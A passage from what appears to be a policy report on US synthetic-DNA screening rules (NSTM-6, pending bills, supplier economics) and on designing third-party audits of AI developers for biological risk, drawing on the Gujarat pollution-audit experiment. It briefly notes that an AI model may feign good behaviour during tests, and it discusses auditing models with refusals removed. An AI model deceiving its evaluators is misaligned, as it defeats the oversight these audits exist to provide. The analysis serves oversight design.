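Cheaper DNA makes the problem worse. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall told the public radio station KBIA some years ago that the cost of making genes keeps falling while screening costs are "kind of fixed", because a highly paid employee has to spend time on possible matches. If the price of Harrow's typical order fell to $200 and screening still cost $10, screening would rise from 1 percent of the price to 5 percent.

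Gammack writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue, and that suppliers who skip it may win the order. His company would gain if its competitors had to screen, so he isn't neutral. But the White House accepted the same point in the preamble to its 2026 policy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

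Gronvall proposed requiring every federally funded researcher to buy from suppliers that follow the guidelines. Screening, otherwise a burden on suppliers, would then bring them business. The 2024 framework used this idea but weakened it by relying on suppliers' own attestations. Pike could sign the three-sentence attestation at almost no cost, keep its federally funded customers and go on skipping the checks.

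### Eighteen months without a settled rule

The framework's requirements took effect on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework so that suppliers would adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, as quoted in Rutgers's notice to researchers.

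The order identified the right weakness, since nobody could verify an attestation. But the deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement. According to ASPR's page, agencies would revise or replace the framework and an update would follow. ChinaTalk describes the administration as having "nixed" the framework. A supplier could reasonably have been unsure whether it still had to comply.

The old framework also set a date, October 13, 2026, for widening the definition of a sequence of concern. Three years earlier, health department guidance announced in the Federal Register (2023) had recommended that screening evolve to cover all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes the change as a shift "from resemblance to function". Suppliers would have to flag a sequence based on what it does, even if it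 came from no organism on a government list. Officials had promised to issue guidance on this before the change took effect, but they had not done so by October 2.

Suppose Harrow and Pike both wanted to comply. Harrow might buy a broad database of harmful functions that flagged three times as many orders as before, most of them innocent. Pike, by now screening too, might decide that the science supported only a few additions to its old list. Both could attest in good faith that they complied. A third supplier could conclude that the framework had been abandoned and change nothing. Much of the difference in screening would come from the government's silence, and an outsider comparing the three attestations couldn't see that difference.

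EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, advised the government that NIST already had a set of test sequences that evaluators had found effective, with measures for "pass" and "fail" that industry generally supported. The test set matched the existing guidance, so it wouldn't have settled the harder question of function, but the government could still have used it to judge suppliers by a test score instead of a signature.

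### The National Policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on November 5, 2026. The government will phase it in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. It takes full effect in October 2027.

Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and anyone they pass the money to, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The table compares the two designs, drawing mainly on NTI's analysis.

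| Feature | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The supplier's own attestation | Certification as an Adherent Supplier |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Minimum length | 200 nucleotides, until October 13, 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| What counts as dangerous | Best match to a federally regulated organism or toxin, with a wider definition due in October 2026 | A list and an algorithm that NIST maintains |
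| Testing | No routine government test | NIST red-teams screeners and suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI; suppliers report concerns they can't resolve |
| Records | Kept by the supplier | Kept for at least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Controls on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited offline use |
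| Consequences | A condition of research funding | Immediate loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility, and exposure under the False Claims Act |
| Who must comply | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | The same |

The most important change is that a supplier can now fail verification. NIST will red-team suppliers as well as their software, which matters because Pike could install a verified screener and then approve nearly every order it flagged. A realistic test of the whole process might reveal this, whereas inspecting the software would not.

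The reporting rule removes some of a supplier's discretion over what gets reported. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier that flagged an order and shipped it anyway had a strong incentive not to report it. Now, if another company runs the screener, that company will report the order directly to the authorities. Suppliers that run their own screeners will still be reporting on themselves.

The effect of testing depends on the pass mark and on what happens to suppliers that fail. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds DNA security work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call NSTM-6 "a big step" towards those targets. The targets are ambitious compared with the results of the covert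 test, but if 90 of 100 suppliers passed, ten would still be shipping material they should have stopped.

For that reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That goal conflicts with ordinary accountability. Publishing each supplier's results would shame the weak ones, as King and Lenox's study shamed the chemical industry, but it could also show an attacker which ones to use. NIST may have to keep the details confidential and quickly remove failing suppliers from the certified list.

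### Penalties for the buyer

NSTM-6 puts much of the legal risk on the buyer. Compliance affects whether the government will pay a research grant, so a university that falsely claims to have followed the policy could be sued under the False Claims Act, which also covers false claims made with reckless disregard for the truth. According to NTI, a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

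A recent cybersecurity case gives an idea of the stakes. *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a settlement by two related defense contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that they had failed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts, including NIST controls, although consultants had told them that dozens of controls were missing. They paid $13 million, twice the government's claimed loss, without admitting liability. A university that ignored its own biosafety officer's warnings about uncertified suppliers would be in a somewhat similar position.

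Fear of such a case should make universities check that their suppliers are on the certified list, but it won't make them check how well those suppliers screen, which universities have no way to judge. The penalties therefore make NIST's testing more valuable. If the testing is weak, universities will buy from suppliers whose certificates are poor evidence of good screening, without anyone breaking a rule.

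王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, welcomes the policy but expects it to add a great deal of work for university biosafety officers and finds some of its key terms vague. Like the coordinators at Eastern, these officers will have to work out what the rules mean in practice. They will also have to find every laboratory that orders DNA and persuade its members to use the right suppliers.

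NIST's workload is the larger worry. Within months, it has to write standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify screeners and red-team suppliers, and the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but doubts that the money is assured. EBRC had asked the government to fund NIST for this work in 2025. Without the money, the government could delay the policy or certify suppliers on weaker evidence, such as paperwork in which they attest to their own screening.

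Benchtop synthesizers are another weak point. Gronvall notes that the new controls apply to newly made machines, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back older ones. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI quotes a line under which agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but finds no mechanism for doing so. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen everyone anyway. A supplier with both covered and uncovered customers might well do so, since running two systems is inconvenient and it could lose its certification over a single mistake.

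A supplier's incentive to get certified depends on how much it sells to federally funded buyers. Suppose a supplier called Pike sells $5 million of DNA a year and keeps 20 percent as profit before any screening costs. Proper screening and certification would cost $300,000 a year, which is the profit on $1.5 million of sales. Getting certified is therefore worthwhile for Pike only if federally funded buyers account for more than 30 percent of its sales. Otherwise, it makes more money by giving up those buyers and selling only to private customers, including anyone trying to avoid a check. A law that covered every sale would change this calculation, because Pike would have to screen or lose its entire $1 million profit.

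Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the main Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), on January 29, 2026, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover every supplier selling to American customers and provides for audits and adversarial testing. The screening requirement would no longer depend on whether the buyer had federal money.

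The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills were still pending on November 12, 2026. NTI sees strengths in each and wants their sponsors to merge them into one that covers all suppliers, resellers and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers. Under its proposal, Commerce would have to issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. NTI is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

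California's AB 1864 proposed similar requirements within the state. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. His objection is stronger against state rules on DNA screening than against the state AI laws. A handful of companies make the leading AI models, and they all want customers in California, whereas many companies make DNA and some could do without customers there.

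A federal law would also provide the permanence that NSTM-6 can't. A future administration can revise executive policy, as suppliers under the 2024 framework found within nine days.

Even a federal law would not reach much of the world's supply. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants Washington and Beijing to include screening in their talks. In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. S. 3741 would affect foreign companies that sell to Americans. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad in this way without a treaty. Foreign suppliers with no American customers would lack this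 incentive.

### Small suppliers and regulatory capture

A uniform rule costs small suppliers a larger share of their sales. Harrow sells $100 million of DNA a year, and screening at $10 an order costs it about $1 million, or 1 percent of sales. At the same rate, Pike would pay $50,000. But Pike also needs at least one specialist who can judge flagged orders, software, secure records and somebody to handle certification, which bring its bill to $300,000. That is 6 percent of its sales, enough to push a small company out of the market or into a merger.

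Small suppliers therefore have reason to be suspicious when large ones ask for regulation. Harrow already pays for screening, so a legal duty to screen would cost it little and raise its competitors' costs. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. These companies may sincerely fear an attack and also welcome the advantage over their competitors.

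Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, among the main risks for screening policy. This could happen through the pass mark. EBRC counted industry's general support for NIST's measures in their favor, reasonably, because suppliers are more likely to accept a test they consider fair. But if every established supplier supports a pass mark, they may all already meet it. It would then keep out newcomers without improving anyone's screening. The safest remedy is for NIST to base the mark on what its red-teamers can get past suppliers, and to raise it when they succeed.

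Cost is easier to deal with than capture. Hopkins recommends expanding the American third-party screening industry, which would let Pike buy checks as it needs them. Open-source screening tools exist, and if NIST verified a free one, Pike would pay little for software, though it would still have to pay for its specialist's time. A shared service that reviewed flagged orders for many small suppliers could reduce that cost, and its reviewers would see far more suspicious orders than Pike's lone specialist would.

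The case for exempting small companies is weaker in DNA synthesis than in AI, though an exemption would be simpler. The state AI laws spare smaller developers most of their duties. A small AI developer usually has a less capable model, but a small supplier's DNA works as well as a large one's.

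## How audits and tests can measure substance

NIST will test DNA suppliers itself, but most plans for checking AI developers rely on private auditors. Even a truthful audit can mislead the public. If Marlow, the imaginary developer, picks its auditor each year, a strict firm risks losing the contract to a lenient one. If Marlow also controls access, it can hold back the version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, or the logs that record how often its filters fail. If the standard is Marlow's own framework, the auditor can confirm only that the company did what it chose to promise. An auditor who only reads documents can learn that Marlow ran a biological test, but not whether the test could have found anything.

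Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained the reliance on documents in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In Britain, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Outsiders find it hard to judge such work directly, so auditors examined each organization's own system of controls, which Power called the "control of control". Organizations then built the records and procedures that auditors look for. Power worried that audits can reassure people without revealing very much. He argues from examples, though, and doesn't measure how often audits fail.

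### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

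Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some audit reports reportedly sold for as little as 10,000 (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

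The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 control plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the experiment changed four things during 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
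- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

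Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so they didn't look suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors' readings under the old system averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system raised readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of that gap. The improvement held within audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so it didn't come from better firms joining the experiment.

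Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Higher fees wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and back-checks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

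### What carries over to AI

AI auditors have almost the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's experience also suggests that rotation and the threat of decertification are weak remedies while the client still chooses and pays the auditor. A low price is a useful warning sign in both fields. The largest laboratory trial of biological uplift cost $1.9 million, so an audit costing a tenth of that can't have included a comparable trial.

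The measurement itself carries over much less well. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Biological uplift has no agreed unit and no legal limit. Suppose one honest team trains novices well to use Marlow's model and finds that the model makes them 1.8 times as likely to complete a laboratory task, while another honest team gives them no training and finds 1.2. A regulator couldn't call either result false. If it paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, as in Gujarat, auditors would learn to use the same method whether or not it was any good.

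A regulator could instead test auditors on cases where it knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the regulator could have auditors examine a copy of a model with one filter switched off, or a model trained on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Auditors who missed the change would lose work. The regulator could measure auditors' skill this way without first settling how to measure biological danger.

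There are so few AI developers that a regulator could repeat part of every audit instead of back-checking a random sample. Random checks work better when an auditor takes many readings. If each reading has a 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked. But an AI auditor might sign only one major report a year, and a 20 percent rate would miss it four times out of five.

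Unlike a chimney, an AI model may feign good behavior during a test. Anthropic says evaluators must be able to tell when a test has failed for reasons like this, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Repeating the test in the same way wouldn't reveal the deception, since the model could behave the same way both times.

### Designing a biosecurity audit

As in Gujarat, a public body should assign auditors from an approved pool and pay them from a common fund. A levy on large developers could finance the fund. Illinois already plans to charge them a share of the cost of administering its AI law, and could collect audit fees in the same way. With few qualified auditors, assignment would be less random than in Gujarat, but Marlow still couldn't dismiss an auditor for writing an unfavorable report.

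The auditor needs access to a version of the model with its refusals removed, the full results of past biological tests, the filter logs and the staff who ran the tests. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees and disclose any limits on what evaluators may see. Private interviews are particularly important in biosecurity because scientists have good reasons not to write down everything they find.

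Someone other than the developer should set the minimum standard. It could start without a numerical limit on uplift and require every developer to test the same version of its model, give testers a minimum amount of time and tools, and state beforehand which result would count as a failure. This would stop Marlow from passing with a test that detects only a tenth of dangerous models.

Unannounced tests are easier to run on an AI model than in a factory. A tester can open an ordinary account and question a deployed model at any time without the developer knowing. Such tests would help catch changes like the ones SecureBio found between May and July 2026, when two leading models began answering more dangerous questions. The law would have to protect authorized testers, because developers may otherwise suspend their accounts for repeated questions about pathogens. Some tests, such as those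 of the security of a model's weights, are harder to keep secret because they take some cooperation from inside the company.

The public could learn whether Marlow passed, how serious any failure was and when the company fixed it, while only officials with security clearance saw the details of dangerous capabilities. Marlow also needs a deadline for responding to serious findings, because otherwise it could publish an alarming report and change nothing. It could have 30 days to fix the problem, restrict the model or persuade the regulator that the auditor was wrong.

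### Why a thin document passes

Suppose Marlow promises in its framework to "assess biological risk before major releases using methods it considers appropriate". Marlow gives its model a multiple-choice test that can't show whether the model could give practical help in a laboratory. An executive reviews the score, files a memo and approves the release. The auditor confirms that Marlow ran an assessment, chose the method and reviewed the result, so Marlow passes with no deviations.

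Tern, an imaginary competitor that is more careful than Marlow, promises to test its model with refusals removed, run a trial with novices and have six outside biologists review the model, all at least eight weeks before release. It does all three, but one biologist finishes three days late. The auditor has to consider whether to record a deviation, so Tern may get a worse report than Marlow even though it knows far more about its model.

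An audit of this kind misses means–ends decoupling and rewards companies for promising less, so the dispute over Anthropic's thin legal framework will matter more once audits begin. An auditor could partly correct for this by reporting how demanding each promise was as well as whether the company kept it. A required minimum would be better, because without one a company could still write a weak framework and accept the criticism.

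### The laws and pledges so far

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | Access | Standard | Publication | Action after a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer; its payment can't depend on the result | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, under the developer's security rules | The act, including the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Auditor recommends improvements; no deadline to adopt them |
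| California SB 813, designation rules due by 2028 | Voluntary; the company may pay market rates | Left to the contract | Methods the verifier proposes when it applies | Verifier reports yearly on its methods | No duty |
| California AB 1405, registry by 2029 | The company hires a registered auditor | Depends on the engagement | Rules for the auditor's conduct | Auditor reports to the company | Penalties aim at auditor misconduct |
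| White House accord, September 2026 | The company chooses; funding unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic chooses; it pays Accenture, while some nonprofits may use their own funds | Close to an employee's for METR, less for others | No agreed standard | METR can publish without approval; SecureBio can't | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI chooses; contracts unfinished in October 2026 | Depends on the contracts | Depends on the contracts | Depends on the contracts | Voluntary |
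| Great American AI Act, a federal draft | The developer retains a federally licensed verifier | Not yet law | Not yet law | Not yet law | Not yet law |

Under all these schemes, the audited company chooses its auditor. That was the first thing the researchers changed in Gujarat, and no legislature or AI company has yet done the same.

Illinois comes closest to requiring real audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes are "actually operating as intended". That description is fair, and the Illinois law improves on those in California and New York, but a process can work as the company intended and still fail to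 detect the danger.

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed bars the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor can take a fee, but the act doesn't specify whether other business between them counts as a financial interest. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier AI safety, but the act doesn't mention biologists. The developer can forbid note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

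The act doesn't expressly require the auditor to test a model. A determined auditor could argue that it needs to, since it must be given access to everything reasonably necessary for its work, but that work is an audit of compliance. Audits are also annual rather than tied to releases, so Marlow could launch and replace a model between audits. Unlike Gujarat's old system, the act doesn't make companies change auditors.

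The state receives only a redacted report, and even a copy that officials request is "subject to the redactions" the act permits. Public safety is one of the permitted grounds, so the officials enforcing the law might never see the most serious biological findings. The report could still help the attorney general, because a signed account of how Marlow broke its framework would be useful evidence in a lawsuit.

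California's laws regulate AI auditors but don't require audits. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of SB 813's author calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risk, but the law explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers some reason to get an audit, without the automatic immunity that would make a lenient auditor very valuable.

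AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from selling certain AI audits from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it bans auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced these fixed periods with a general ban on conflicts of interest. The change makes it easier to recruit from a small pool of experts, but an auditor who hopes to join Marlow next year has a reason to audit it leniently.

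A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would produce "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber generally speaks for companies that would rather avoid new duties, but its criticism is sound, because a registry can confirm who an auditor is without showing whether the auditor can recognize a dangerous model.

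Federal plans are less settled. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Great American AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft that would have the government license and oversee verification organizations, which large developers would hire for audits. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred new state obligations on third-party audits. Illinois has offered to accept compliance with a future federal law in place of its own requirements, provided the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent.

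### Evaluators inside the companies

The White House accord asks companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Funding, access and reporting lines are still unsettled, according to the report. For now, the companies decide these matters themselves.

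Anthropic has gone furthest. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those in the Illinois act because outsiders can at least learn when METR objects to a redaction.

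SecureBio, the biosecurity reviewer, has much less freedom. According to CNA, it is examining the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest of three access tiers. That tier allows only narrow investigations, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Some biological details should stay secret, but METR's terms would let Anthropic remove them without letting it block the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't work. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

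Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access well but overstates its authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, and the bank doesn't choose them. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it became inconvenient, though doing so would do some harm to its reputation.

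Accenture, the consulting firm, is Anthropic's other main evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose far more than an audit fee by upsetting Anthropic, so it has a stronger motive to be lenient than the auditors in Gujarat had.

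OpenAI has also promised to embed assessors. In October 2026 it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But if employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators will learn less from them, whatever access they have under their contracts.

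### Making audit quality visible

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants to make rigorous outside audits normal at leading AI companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to judge how much an audit could have found, and so distinguish Marlow's clean report, based on a week of reading documents, from Tern's, based on six months of testing.

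The main objection is that very few people have the expertise that higher levels need. A biosecurity auditor has to understand pathogens, laboratory work and AI, and ideally wouldn't depend on any developer for income. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying of the METR team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He has seen auditors of large systems find real problems in the areas they had time to reach and miss problems elsewhere.

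Krell is right that a small team can't inspect everything, but it may not have to. Gujarat's back-checkers repeated only a fifth of the readings. A small team checking a random sample that the company can't predict or influence would provide much stronger evidence than six people reading whatever Anthropic sends them. A shared team of biosecurity specialists could also work across several developers, instead of each company competing to hire its own.

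### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, now a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a larger role for private firms. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licenses from those that failed.

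The federal draft borrows the licensing, and SB 813 offers a voluntary version. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme, in which companies that passed a voluntary check would earn a seal of approval. These schemes are appealing because private firms can pay staff more than a government agency can and rewrite a test in weeks, which matters when a new model arrives every few months.

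Private regulators could be captured by the companies they regulate, because those companies pay them. Competition could then reward the most lenient regulator, as it did in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes. That could work where failures are frequent and visible, but biological attacks are too rare to show which regulators do better, so the government would have to use known-answer tests and random re-tests instead. It could also assign developers to regulators, which would reduce the competition Hadfield and Clark wanted but remove the strongest reason to be lenient.

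### An outside standard-setter

American accounting separates jobs that most AI schemes combine. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for companies' accounts, private firms audit the accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors. A company therefore can't write its own definition of profit and then pay an auditor to confirm that it followed that definition. Congress created the oversight board in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them.

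Accounting is only a partial model, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified for mandatory auditor rotation in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. Still, a shared standard would deal with thin frameworks better than AVERI's levels or licensed regulators could alone. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for AI auditors, including a minimum level and a more demanding one. The final law has working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

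A public standard is harder to write in biology than in accounting because, if the standard-setter published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass and attackers might learn what to ask. SecureBio wants standardized tests so that scores are comparable across models, but it withheld the name of the topic that most models in its own study handled badly. The standard-setter could publish its methods and pass marks but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, as examination boards do.

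Secret questions and redacted reports require someone outside the company who can see everything. Otherwise, Marlow could cite public safety to hide a dangerous or merely embarrassing result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testing agreements with five leading developers and could be a suitable place to keep the full biological findings, if Congress gave it the authority and staff. The center could then send a state a short statement that an audit had found a serious failure, and the state could order a fix without receiving the dangerous details.

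## Penalties, incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer's response to a serious failure found in an audit depends partly on the cost of ignoring it. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $47 billion, roughly the scale of the leading developers in 2026, takes in that much in about eleven minutes. The European Union can fine the same company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which is $1.41 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

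### The size of each sanction

| Rule | Maximum sanction | What can trigger it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A missing or deficient document, a false statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported incident, or a breach of the company's own framework | The attorney general, through a court |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Much the same failures | The attorney general, through a court |
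| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A breach of the duties on general-purpose models, or a refused or misleading answer to officials | The European Commission |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus court orders | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | The attorney general; private parties can seek court orders but not penalties |
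| NSTM-6, for buyers of synthetic DNA | Loss of federal research funding and up to five years of ineligibility | Breaking the policy, for example by using an uncertified supplier | Federal funding agencies |

SB 53's penalty clause, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, ties the amount to the severity of the violation but has no rule for counting violations. If Marlow, the imaginary developer, skipped four promised biological tests on each of three models, the attorney general could argue for twelve violations and Marlow for three.

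How violations are counted matters even more under the Unfair Competition Law, a much older statute with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California judge counted about 275,000 deceptive communications by Johnson & Johnson and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the total to about $302 million in 2022. A developer that misled millions of customers about its safety testing could therefore owe far more under this law than under the one written for AI.

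In Marlow's invented figures, the larger European fine makes a show of compliance unprofitable at a lower chance of exposure. With a $1 million penalty, the show is profitable unless that chance is at least about 55 percent. Marlow has $800 million in annual revenue, so its maximum European fine is $24 million, which lowers the threshold to 38 percent. For a developer with $47 billion in revenue and the same testing costs, the threshold would be about 2 percent, because a percentage fine grows with the company while the cost of a proper biological trial stays much the same. But the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so the fine for a first offense would probably be far below the maximum.

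### Europe's first information requests

The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information that month. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents about a model, evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer to a request, even if the model is safe.

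A request doesn't mean that the company has broken the law, but it is a good way to expose compliance theatre, because officials can ask about things a developer would never choose to publish. Marlow's framework might describe its biological tests in two vague sentences. If the Commission asked which result would have stopped the last release, Marlow would have to name one or admit none existed.

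### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, in what Reuters describes as the first case that any state has filed over the cyberattacks.

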